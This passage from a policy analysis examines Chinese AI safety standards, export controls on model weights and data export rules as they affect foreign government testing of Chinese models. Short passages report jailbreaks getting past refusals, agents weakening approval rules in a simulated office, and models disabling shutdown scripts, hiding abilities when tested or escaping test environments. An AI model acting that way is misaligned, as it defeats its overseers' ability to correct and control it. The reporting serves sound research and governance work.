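With a sample of 1,000 questions, luck has little effect on the result. A model that answers 88% of this bank acceptably would have less than a 1% chance of passing. The quality of the questions is a bigger problem. Each assessor builds its own bank, so scores of 93% for one model and 91% for another don't show which is safer. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. If those questions appear again in the formal assessment, the score partly measures how well the model has memorized them.

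The pass mark is also an average over all the risks. If 50 questions covered one risk, about 25 would appear in the sample of 1,000, and a model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 points. Officials would be unlikely to accept that if the questions were about overthrowing the state, whatever the average. But averaging works better for common, minor harms than for rare, serious ones. A Western evaluator would treat ten answers with usable instructions for making a nerve agent as an emergency, but they would lower the model's score by only one point.

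### What the assessment leaves out

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or about a model escaping its developer's control. A developer could include questions on weapons under headings such as terrorism or national security, and some probably do. But a model passes by refusing those questions, so the test doesn't show what it could do if someone got around the refusals. A model that refused 95% of plainly worded questions, the share the standard requires, could still comply when someone used a common jailbreak, as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did in CAISI's tests.

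The standard does require some computer security measures. Developers must check their models for backdoors, audit their code and watch for attempts to feed the models malicious instructions. These steps protect the models from attackers, but they don't test how well the models could carry out cyberattacks.

Chinese specialists acknowledge this gap. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, wrote that China's rules mainly target content and security problems, not catastrophic risks. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI made the same point about the country's first national standards on AI security when the final versions came out in 2025.

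The gap is wider for agents, which are models that act through software tools, because a test of answers can miss what they do. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in a simulated office where they could read and edit files. Each scenario began with harmless edits and later introduced a risky request, such as weakening an approval rule. A model failed only if it changed a file into an unsafe state, regardless of what it said. Models failed 44.4% of the time overall and 93.3% in scenarios about loss of control. A model that gives inoffensive answers could therefore do well under GB/T 45654-2025 even if it would do very badly on this test.

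Some Chinese institutions test for dangerous abilities, but outside the filing procedure. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that belongs to CnAISDA, reported on 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. According to Zhang and colleagues, the academy rated two models high risk, partly because people without expertise could often get complete attack code from them. These tests are much closer to what CAISI and its British counterpart measure than the filing checks are.

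### What changed in 2026

Official documents now discuss catastrophic risks at length, but the tests that companies have to pass have changed much less.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, passed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. *AI Safety in China* took the new clause as a sign of continued official attention. The clause covers monitoring and assessing AI risks and strengthening oversight, but it describes what the state intends to do and doesn't give developers a new test to pass.

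The latest statement of official thinking is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September. TC260, the technical committee responsible for GB/T 45654-2025, wrote it under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already noted the previous version's growing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. Version 3.0 describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities when they notice a test, or break out of a test environment and attack real systems. It acknowledges that such behavior makes safety tests less reliable.

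The framework also proposes grading AI risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Regulators could use these grades to set stricter duties for the most capable models. For now the framework is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. In a point relevant to foreign testing, it also criticizes closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing their safety mechanisms. That criticism may have been written with American models in mind, but it applies equally to any Chinese model whose weights stay private.

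In July, a research center under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build an official safety benchmark for generative AI (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The center said that existing frameworks can't meet complex governance needs. Its benchmark will include stress tests and jailbreaks, which would be an improvement. But it will cover 31 risks in five categories, as does GB/T 45654-2025, which the center helped draft. If the risks are the same, the benchmark will also omit hacking ability and loss of control.

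China also requires another kind of assessment for AI companions and other services that imitate people. According to the University of Cologne, a provider needs an assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. None of these triggers depends on how dangerous the underlying model is. The final regulation softened several earlier requirements but banned virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

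The courts may do more to encourage testing. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). The official commentary adds that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A developer might therefore want test results it can show a court, but a Chinese evaluator could provide them.

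None of this seems to have created a binding duty to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, though Zhang and colleagues recommended one in June. Existing commitments are voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess models before releasing them, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. When DeepSeek and MiniMax tightened their release rules in December 2026, an academic Ma interviewed for Global Times called the changes "self-initiated".

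### Whether a private foreign test requires filing

Going by their text, the Measures don't cover a private test by government evaluators in London or Washington, because they apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They would cover API access if the developer offered it to the public in China, but not if the only user were a foreign institute. A private test also has no evident capacity to shape public opinion, so Article 17 wouldn't apply either.

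Testing at the developer's offices in Beijing is slightly less clear, because the testers would be in the mainland. The Measures don't define "the public", but it would be strange to read the term as including a few invited officials under a confidentiality agreement. A developer worried about this could host the testers in Hong Kong, which Chinese regulations of this kind treat as outside the mainland.

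A foreign test could therefore happen before, during or after the filing. The best time is probably while the developer is preparing its own security assessment, when the model is nearly finished but the developer can still change it.

Chinese developers regularly publish model weights, making them available to every government in the world, and the filing rules don't stop them. The same rules probably also don't prevent a developer from showing one government the model a few weeks earlier. Export controls on AI technology could still apply to a test that is exempt from filing.

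### What a developer may show to foreigners

The Measures don't forbid a developer to show its model to a foreign government or require it to ask permission. Article 6 encourages international exchange and cooperation "in an equal and mutually beneficial way", wording that favors reciprocity over one-sided access. But the article is a statement of policy, and a developer couldn't rely on it if another law restricted that access.

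The security assessment is harder to share with a foreign government than the model itself. Article 19 requires people and organizations that take part in assessments and inspections to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. This is clearly aimed at officials and outside evaluators, who might otherwise sell what they learn. A developer can normally disclose its own trade secrets, but if officials treated part of an assessment as a state secret, the developer would have to withhold that part. Article 11 also requires the developer to protect what its users type, so it couldn't simply hand over chat records to show how the model behaves.

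The keyword list might be the most awkward item to share. The standard calls for at least 10,000 terms, updated weekly, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and moral risks. The list would give a foreign government a detailed, current guide to what Chinese censors worry about. It has no bearing on whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so a sensible agreement would leave it out. Test reports that contain certain kinds of data may also need a data export assessment before they leave China.

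Developers rarely publish their results even where nothing prevents it. Of the 857 models SemiAnalysis counted, 813 had no safety disclosure of any kind, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of those models must have powered services that went through filing, so the CAC has presumably seen many assessments that the public hasn't.

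### What officials can demand informally

A developer deciding whether to work with a foreign government would consider how the CAC might react, as well as the text of the Measures. It will need the CAC's cooperation for its next service, and the CAC has no deadline and doesn't have to publish its reasons. An official who disliked a foreign test could ask for another round of corrections or order an inspection under Article 19. The developer would find it hard to prove that the foreign test was the cause.

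Chinese officials have already given companies their views on access without waiting for a new law. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to the companies' models. The meetings came shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model had caused alarm about cyber defenses. After such a meeting, a company would be unlikely to offer the British government early access to its next model without first asking Chinese officials.

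This informal power can also help a foreign tester. If Beijing wanted a test to go ahead, the CAC could tell the developer that it had no objection, without anyone having to amend the Measures. Officials might still prefer a written policy, since the person who approved a test would otherwise take the blame if it went wrong.

### Whether the two sides could exchange results

Chinese security assessments would offer a Western government little in a trade. It would learn that a model gave acceptable answers to, say, 93% of a set of questions the government hadn't seen, mostly on subjects that don't concern it. It would learn nothing reliable about whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons. Training data records might interest it more because they could help show whether a high benchmark score was genuine, but developers would guard them closely for the same reason.

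The CAC would also have little use for a CAISI report. It needs to know whether a model will produce banned political content, and CAISI wants models to give the opposite answers on that subject. Leading American developers also don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the CAC has no filings from them to rule on. Other parts of the Chinese government would be very interested in detailed results on American models' hacking ability, so Washington has good reason not to share them.

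The two kinds of test overlap in a few places. Both sides want to know whether a model resists jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. These subjects are less sensitive than weapons, and a model's developer benefits if another tester finds a weakness first. But results are comparable only if testers use the same questions and attacks, and the present standard doesn't require that even of two Chinese developers.

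Tests that Chinese companies and institutes run voluntarily look more useful for an exchange with foreign governments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework in July 2025 with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The four risks in DeepSeek's new policy closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. If DeepSeek shared a risk report, a European regulator could read it without converting its risk categories.

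## Export rules for model weights and other AI technology

A foreign test that needs no filing with the CAC could still count as a technology export. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Georgetown's CSET counts it among three main documents that list what China controls. The other two cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2026 MOFCOM proposed adding large AI models to the catalogue, with very different terms for API access and for copies of the weights.

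### From the July talks to the October announcement

The meetings with Alibaba and ByteDance that came to light in July were part of talks that had begun in June. MOFCOM led the talks, and China's state planning agency was also involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. RANE also noted that Washington had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the restrictions could apply to unreleased versions, which are the ones a pre-release tester would want.

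The Financial Times reported on July 21 that MOFCOM was also consulting Z.ai, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic reported in *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) that the proposals also covered training data and chip designs.

That same month, leaders of Chinese AI labs told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Both accounts can be true, since MOFCOM was asking about future rules. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable.

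The companies seem to have influenced the result. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the discussions, said that the criteria for some AI items had kept changing since the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. They spoke to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, for its long defense of the new rules, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

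### The draft list and the registration duty

On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. The public can comment on the proposal until November 15. Under the same announcement, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This requirement began on October 16 and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

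Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, and the others concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries propose to ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Only the registration duty was already in force, but some early coverage suggested that the restrictions were too, such as the Fortune article *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026).

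The ministries do not appear to have adopted the list by early December 2026. An earlier revision took about a year, from MOFCOM's draft in late 2022 to the final version, which was published and took effect on December 21, 2023. The final version was narrower than the draft, partly because of comments from industry, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), from the law firm Han Kun. The AI thresholds could also change before adoption. But the earlier revision may be a poor guide to this one, because it cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134 at a time when Beijing was trying to make technology trade easier.

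Under the duty now in force, a company must register if one of these applies:

- It transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses a listed technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
- MOFCOM has explicitly told companies to register in such a case.

The change of control resembles the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026. 荣 (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, that the case helped bring about the new controls.

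To register, the company gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The company must decide for itself whether its technology is covered, according to MOFCOM's spokesperson in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), a transcript published by CCTV. The announcement mentions no approval, waiting period or grounds for refusal. Read literally, it would even let a company register and export a technology that the ministries propose to ban, if no other rule prevented it, though a company would be foolish to rely on that reading without asking MOFCOM first.

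If the registration duty applies, the developer has to tell MOFCOM which foreign institute is getting its model and why. Officials can't refuse the registration, but it would prevent the developer and the institute from keeping the arrangement secret from Beijing.

### Which models the draft would restrict

荣 gives the most detailed account of the annex that lists the technologies. A large model would need an export license if it met any one of three thresholds:

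- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top 10 in the world.

Yuyuan Tantian gives the same three figures. The business news outlet Caixin (财新网) also reports the limit of 2 trillion parameters in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

Most large Chinese models will probably reach the parameter limit long before the computing limit. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token (a word or part of one) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. For example, if a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about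 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the computing limit, but the model would still need a license because of its size.

According to 荣, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and MiniMax's M4 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro is under the limit, with 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the global top 10.

A model's training data can also bring it under the controls, whatever its size. The draft would restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. It would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a stricter category for data that bears on matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. An ordinary chatbot trained mostly on public text seems unlikely to contain core data, but a version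 built for a ministry might. A foreign tester couldn't tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on such data and would have to rely on the developer's word.

### Agents and hacking tools

The draft has separate criteria for agents. According to 荣, an agent system would be restricted if it could do any one of the following:

- break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with the breakdown at least 80% accurate and at least 90% of the steps successful
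- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent needs
- choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, and succeed 90% of the time when it combines three or more

An alternative set of criteria, all of which an agent must meet, covers fast decisions in changing conditions, such as those in strategy games. The ministries would ban the export of high-performing agents designed or mainly used for critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work.

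These criteria could affect a foreign test even if the model stayed in China. Evaluators often run a model inside software that helps it plan and use tools. If the developer built that software, sending it to the foreign testers could itself be an export. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, so software that helped a model do well on that test might meet the first criterion.

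The hacking items matter more to a foreign tester. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A spokesperson for MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) told reporters that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and might reach malicious groups.

It isn't clear whether either item applies to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Almost any capable coding model can write some malicious code, so a broad reading of the ban would cover nearly every model that Chinese companies publish. That would contradict MOFCOM's promise to encourage open source. The ban more likely targets systems built or specially trained for attacks. The unrestricted version of M4 is a harder case, and MiniMax would have good reason to ask regulators before showing it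 to foreigners.

### The line between service and transfer

MOFCOM's main test is whether a restricted technology leaves China. It applied this test to the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. The controls on large models would not cover API access, apps, websites or software rented over the internet, even if the model behind them were restricted, but they would cover deploying a restricted model on computers abroad.

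The difference arises because the developer can cut off API access, but neither the developer nor MOFCOM can do much about weights that have left the country.

MOFCOM also excludes from the controls lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, even though some of the technology then leaves China. It probably regards such models as too weak to matter. Its answer about API access describes only the position after the list takes effect, and it mentions the controls on large models but not those on agents or hacking tools. The same logic should apply to those controls, but MOFCOM hasn't confirmed that.

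### Automatic licenses, public technology and WAICO

For some exports of restricted AI technology, MOFCOM proposes automatic licenses, under which a company can export more or less as soon as it applies. MOFCOM named five uses:

- releasing AI technology as open source
- building and running the company's own computing centers abroad
- having chips manufactured abroad
- joint research and development using foreign resources
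- taking part in setting international standards

Deploying a model on the developer's own cloud abroad can also qualify. The list of uses does not name safety testing, but it ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", and MOFCOM could add safety testing without restructuring the rules.

Joint research is probably the closest fit. A Chinese developer and a foreign institute working on better ways to measure hacking ability could plausibly describe the work as joint research using foreign resources. An ordinary test that helps a foreign government judge a rival's model would be harder to describe that way. Both readings are guesses about how officials would apply wording that doesn't mention testing.

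Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt from the export rules. This exemption covers the kind of testing CAISI does now, but not testing of unreleased models or closed ones such as ERNIE 5.0.

Under these terms, a developer may need an ordinary license to lend its weights to one foreign institute for three weeks under a confidentiality agreement, even though it can expect an automatic license to publish them worldwide. The loan is safer by most measures, because the institute could delete its copy and the developer could still decide not to release the model. MOFCOM may not have considered testing when it wrote the list. If so, it could easily fix this by making pre-release testing eligible for an automatic license.

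MOFCOM also promises "more convenience and support" for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body promoted by China. The exports must be needed for building members' AI capacity, sharing technology or writing common rules. Safety testing could count as part of writing common rules, but MOFCOM hasn't explained what the support would consist of, and a Western government would have to join WAICO to use it. MOFCOM says the revision doesn't target any particular country, though the promised support would favor WAICO members.

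### The rules applied to each level of access

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to a foreign government's test of an unreleased model that meets one of the thresholds. Apart from MOFCOM's answers on API access and deployment abroad, the entries are interpretation.

| What the tester gets | Registration duty now in force | Draft list, if adopted unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Probably doesn't apply | Outside the controls on large models |
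| API access with reduced safeguards | Probably doesn't apply | Outside the controls on large models; unclear for hacking tools |
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Probably doesn't apply to running the model; unclear if testers learn technical secrets | The same |
| Custody of the weights abroad | Probably applies | License needed; an automatic one is uncertain |

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't move its weights, so the second level should be treated the same as the first. The hacking items make this less certain. If a tester has the model write working attack code, the code leaves China, but the technology used to write it stays there. MOFCOM could reasonably treat the code as a product, and its spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. But officials worried about giving a foreign intelligence service new attack methods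 might not accept that distinction.

When testing takes place on the developer's premises, the export risk comes from what the testers learn, because China's regulations on technology trade count the transfer of technical secrets as an export. Letting testers watch the model work through a problem is probably safe, but explaining how the company trained it might not be. The developer could limit the risk by agreeing beforehand which records the testers may see.

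Whether a foreign institute can hold the weights depends on whether lending them counts as licensing technology for use abroad. It probably does, though neither ministry has addressed testing. The announcement gives intellectual property licensing as just one example of the category, so other kinds of permission can qualify. An institute that borrows the weights gets permission to run the model abroad, even if it pays nothing. China's technology trade regulations also cover transfers made through economic and technical cooperation, so a loan could be covered even if nobody profits from it.

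A copy of the weights on a server in London has left China, which is the movement MOFCOM wants to control. A developer could answer that testers examine a technology and don't use it in the ordinary sense, but that might be persuasive only if the rules were just about commercial rights. Calling the arrangement a loan probably wouldn't help much. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), also from Han Kun, observed in April that regulators were looking past formal changes of ownership to the substance of a transfer. It added that China's dual-use controls run in parallel with the catalogue, so a license under one regime might not be enough.

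The developer could avoid much of this by putting the weights on its own cloud in a third country and letting the testers connect to it. That would still be an export, but of a kind that can get an automatic license. The testers would not have custody of the weights, because the developer would control the machines, and it could watch the tests.

### Ranking a model that nobody has seen

A developer can check two of the three thresholds before release, since it knows how many parameters its model has and how much computing it used. The top-10 threshold is harder to check because an unreleased model doesn't appear in any public ranking. The published accounts of the annex don't specify which ranking applies, who would produce it or the date on which a model's position counts.

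The result could depend on how models are counted. If three American companies each had three models ahead of the best Chinese one, a top ten of individual models would leave one place for China. A top ten that counted only each company's best model would leave seven places for everyone else. The choice of benchmarks also matters, as the argument over V4 Pro showed.

Exporters judge for themselves whether the rules cover them, so a developer would probably run public benchmarks on its new model to see whether it ranks in the top 10. A cautious company would register if the result was close. A company that advertises a model as world-leading also can't easily tell MOFCOM that the model falls outside the top 10.

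A foreign test could change the model's legal position. Suppose a British institute tested a model of 1 trillion parameters through an API and ranked it sixth in the world. The controls on large models would not have covered the API test, but the result would be good evidence that the weights were restricted. A developer planning to share both API access and the weights would want to settle whether it could export the weights before allowing the API test. The ranking makes no difference for M4, because its size alone puts it over the limit.

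### The first registrations, and the argument over closure

Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone on to open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The post doesn't name the models or the recipients. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, pointed out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration didn't give the company its first access to the foreign market.

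The speed is mildly encouraging for a foreign tester because it suggests that MOFCOM wasn't using registration to delay ordinary business. But the report comes from an account affiliated with state media, in a post written to calm fears of a ban, and it concerns open-source release, which Beijing has promised to make easy. Nobody is known to have registered a transfer of unreleased weights to a foreign government.

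Chinese official media deny that the country is closing itself off. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited analysts who said that the list wouldn't impede exchanges and that companies could still export restricted technologies by following the rules. Yuyuan Tantian praised open weights because they let more research institutes, and even government departments, test models for safety. It didn't say whether it meant foreign governments, and its argument applies only to weights that are already public.

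The proposal's text supports much of this. API sales can continue, public models are exempt and new open releases can get automatic licenses. The October draft should ease fears from July that Beijing would keep all its best models at home.

But the draft would also let Beijing cut off access later, because companies would depend on officials continuing to grant licenses, even automatic ones. MOFCOM could end automatic licensing for open-source releases or lower the thresholds, and it can already require registration in new situations by issuing a notice. In July, Gradient Flow advised businesses to keep a backup for any product that depended on a Chinese open model, and that still seems sensible.

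荣 sees the list partly as a bargaining chip for international talks on AI governance. Used this way, the list would make it harder for a developer to arrange a foreign test privately but easier for Beijing to offer one in a deal, since officials would control something the other side wanted.

The planned release of M4's weights may provide the first public evidence of how automatic the licenses are. If the list takes effect before the release, MiniMax will need a license. Otherwise, it will probably have to register. A long delay wouldn't prove that MOFCOM caused it, because the company's safety evaluations could also delay the release.

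## Rules on sending test data and findings abroad

Even if a model's weights stay in China, foreign testing sends other material across the border. Testers send prompts into China and receive the model's outputs. The developer might also send them logs, samples of the training data, or technical documents on how it built the model. The findings mostly travel into China, because the testers write them up abroad and then share them with the developer.

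China's Data Security Law covers all test data and findings, because it defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (Stanford DigiChina translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Most of this material can still leave China freely, since the general export rules restrict only personal information and security-sensitive "important data". Two narrower rules apply to data for foreign law enforcement and to undisclosed software flaws.

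Chat logs are the most likely to contain personal information, since people tell chatbots about their health, money and families. Training samples often contain it too. Technical documents rarely do, but officials might class them as "important data". Model outputs usually contain neither, although a model sometimes repeats personal details it memorized in training.

The CAC explained in July 2022 that data export includes letting an organization abroad view or call up data stored in China. So a tester in London who logs in to read training records on a Beijing server is receiving an export, even if the developer sends no file. MOFCOM treats API access to a model more leniently. The two positions are compatible as long as the API returns only the model's answers, but a developer that also let testers browse its logs couldn't rely on what MOFCOM said about APIs.

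### Three routes for personal information

Chinese law offers three routes for sending personal information abroad. The strictest is the data export assessment, in which the CAC examines the transfer. A developer with less data to send can sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it with the regulator, or have a specialized body certify its handling of the data.

The CAC set the current thresholds in March 2024 in its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024).

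| What the company has exported since January 1 | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None needed |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Data export assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
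| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Data export assessment |
| Any important data | Data export assessment |

The count covers everything the company has exported that year. Sensitive information includes medical and bank details, a person's movements, and anything about children under 14. The exemption for small amounts doesn't cover sensitive information, so exporting even one medical record normally requires a contract or a certificate. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, need an assessment to export any amount of personal information. A chatbot developer probably isn't such an operator, but a large cloud company might be.

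These thresholds are much looser than the original ones. Under the CAC's 2022 measures, a company that handled data on a million people needed an assessment before exporting any personal information, which would have applied to every popular chatbot.

Later rules added procedures without changing the thresholds. Certification measures took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). They apply to the same middle range as the standard contract, as CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* explains. Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China's Data Security*, by a partner at the Chinese law firm JunHe, describes the network data regulations, in force since January 2025. A company that gives personal information or important data to another organization that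 handles data must set out the purpose, method and scope in a contract and keep records of this for at least three years.

The standard contract could be awkward for a foreign government because Chinese law governs it and the recipient agrees to answer the Chinese regulator's questions and cooperate with its inspections. A private evaluator might accept those terms, but CAISI and its British counterpart probably wouldn't. A developer could use certification instead of the contract, though none is known to have sent data to a foreign government that way.

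Under all three routes, a developer must still tell people about the export and, where the law requires it, get their consent. This may be harder than the paperwork for a developer that collected its training text from the web, since it can't contact most of the people concerned.

Regulators enforce these rules. In July 2026, Shanghai's regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) against the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without meeting the assessment requirements. It was the largest fine so far for breaking the data export rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). In 2025, the authorities penalized Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' data to France without using any of the three routes. Conventus Law also describes a hotel company that regulators penalized for illegal transfers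 even though it had applied for an assessment and received the result.

### When nobody knows whether data is important

Any export of important data requires an assessment, however small the amount, but it is hard to know which data is important. The Data Security Law requires regions and government departments to catalogue the important data in their own areas and industries. Companies check their data against these catalogues and report any important data they find. Officials then notify the company of the designation or publish it.

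The law favors the company when it is unclear whether its data counts as important. Under Article 2 of the March 2024 provisions, a developer doesn't need an assessment for data if no department or region has told it that the data is important or publicly designated the data as important. The CAC confirmed this in May 2025. If officials later designate the data and the company needs to keep exporting it, the company has two months to apply for an assessment, and a three-week test might be over by then.

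AI developers may have less protection than this suggests. According to Conventus Law, an industrial standard for identifying important data covers software companies. Under its criteria, important data includes data that bears on AI security or industrial competitiveness, as well as the design documents, methods and source code of export-controlled products. If MOFCOM adopts its October list, a restricted model's technical documents might count as design documents of an export-controlled product.

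China's free trade zones may write "negative lists" of the data that needs one of the three routes, and companies in the zone can export anything else without them. China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026) notes that how much this helps depends on the industry and the data. The Beijing Municipal Government's list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, has a section on AI training data. It classes high-value, sensitive research and development data as important if the data affects the industry's competitiveness. The examples include algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data.

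Read literally, this would require an assessment before a Beijing developer could send its internal test results to London. But a note limits the section to exports of training data, defined as personal information and important data in the samples used to train a model. On that reading, the section doesn't cover test results. It doesn't cover weights either, which fall under the technology export rules. Z.ai, a Beijing company, publishes its weights on an American website, and no regulator is known to have called that an illegal export of important data. That supports the narrower reading. But unreleased material affects competitiveness more than published weights do, so a developer would be wise to get the regulator's view in writing.

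If the developer did have to apply, the CAC would allow the export only if it found no danger to national security or the public interest. The assessment also considers whether the foreign recipient can keep the data secure, which is difficult to argue when the recipient is a rival government. MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* reports that the CAC has disclosed a pass rate for reviews of important data, but an overall rate is little help in predicting the outcome of a case like this. No approval or refusal for a foreign test of an AI model is publicly known.

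Officials would probably find out about a test that used important data, because companies that handle such data must regularly send the authorities reports on the risks. Since August 2026 they have had to do so on fixed timelines, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* (2026).

### A test that exports only prompts and outputs

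Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased Chinese model through an API. It sends 20,000 prompts about hacking and chemistry, and none of the answers contains personal information or important data. The developer doesn't need to use any of the three routes. If some prompts contained information about people in Britain, the answers would normally still be exempt, because Article 4 of the March 2024 provisions exempts foreign personal information that a company processes in China and sends back, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

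If the answers include the names and work email addresses of 300 people in China, the developer is still exempt as long as it exports data on fewer than 100,000 people that year. But if the rest of its business has already exported data on 99,900 other people, the test brings the total to 100,200, and the developer needs a standard contract or a certificate. If an answer includes even one person's medical history, the exemption for small amounts doesn't apply to that answer.

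An API test is therefore likely to fall under these rules only if it tries to extract personal details that the model has memorized. The developer could screen the answers before they leave China, but this would hide part of what the testers want to measure. In practice, regulators might treat a tester the same as the foreign customers who receive similar answers every day.

### A test that exports training records on 1.2 million people

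Suppose instead that the testers suspect a model did well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. The developer offers them training records that contain ordinary personal information on 1.2 million people in China. This is over the limit of 1 million, so the developer needs a data export assessment even if it has exported nothing else that year. If the records also included health or bank details on 15,000 people, those details alone would require an assessment, because the limit for sensitive information is 10,000.

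The developer first writes its own risk assessment, then applies to the CAC through the provincial office. Once the CAC accepts the application, it has 45 working days (nine weeks) to decide, or longer in complicated cases. That is more than twice the 30 days of early access under the American hacking scheme, so the model could easily be on sale before the testers saw any records. An approval lasts three years, which would help an institute that wanted the same kind of data for several models.

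The answer could be different in Beijing. For model training, algorithm development and product testing, the Beijing list raises the assessment threshold for sensitive information in text to 100,000 people. Sending the sensitive details on 15,000 people abroad would then need only a contract or a certificate. For ordinary personal information, the list sets thresholds only for other purposes. A literal reading would therefore exempt the 1.2 million records altogether. This gap may be a drafting slip, and a developer shouldn't rely on it without asking.

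A developer can often avoid the assessment by sending less data. If the testers want to check the general quality of the training data, a random sample of 10,000 records would let them estimate the share of bad records to within about one percentage point. A sample of that size would normally be exempt if the sensitive details were removed.

Sampling doesn't work for finding leaked benchmark questions, because there might be only a few copies among billions of documents. The developer could run the search in China and send the testers only the matching passages. Personal information wouldn't have to leave the country, but the testers would have to trust the developer to search everything.

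### Whether a testing institute counts as law enforcement

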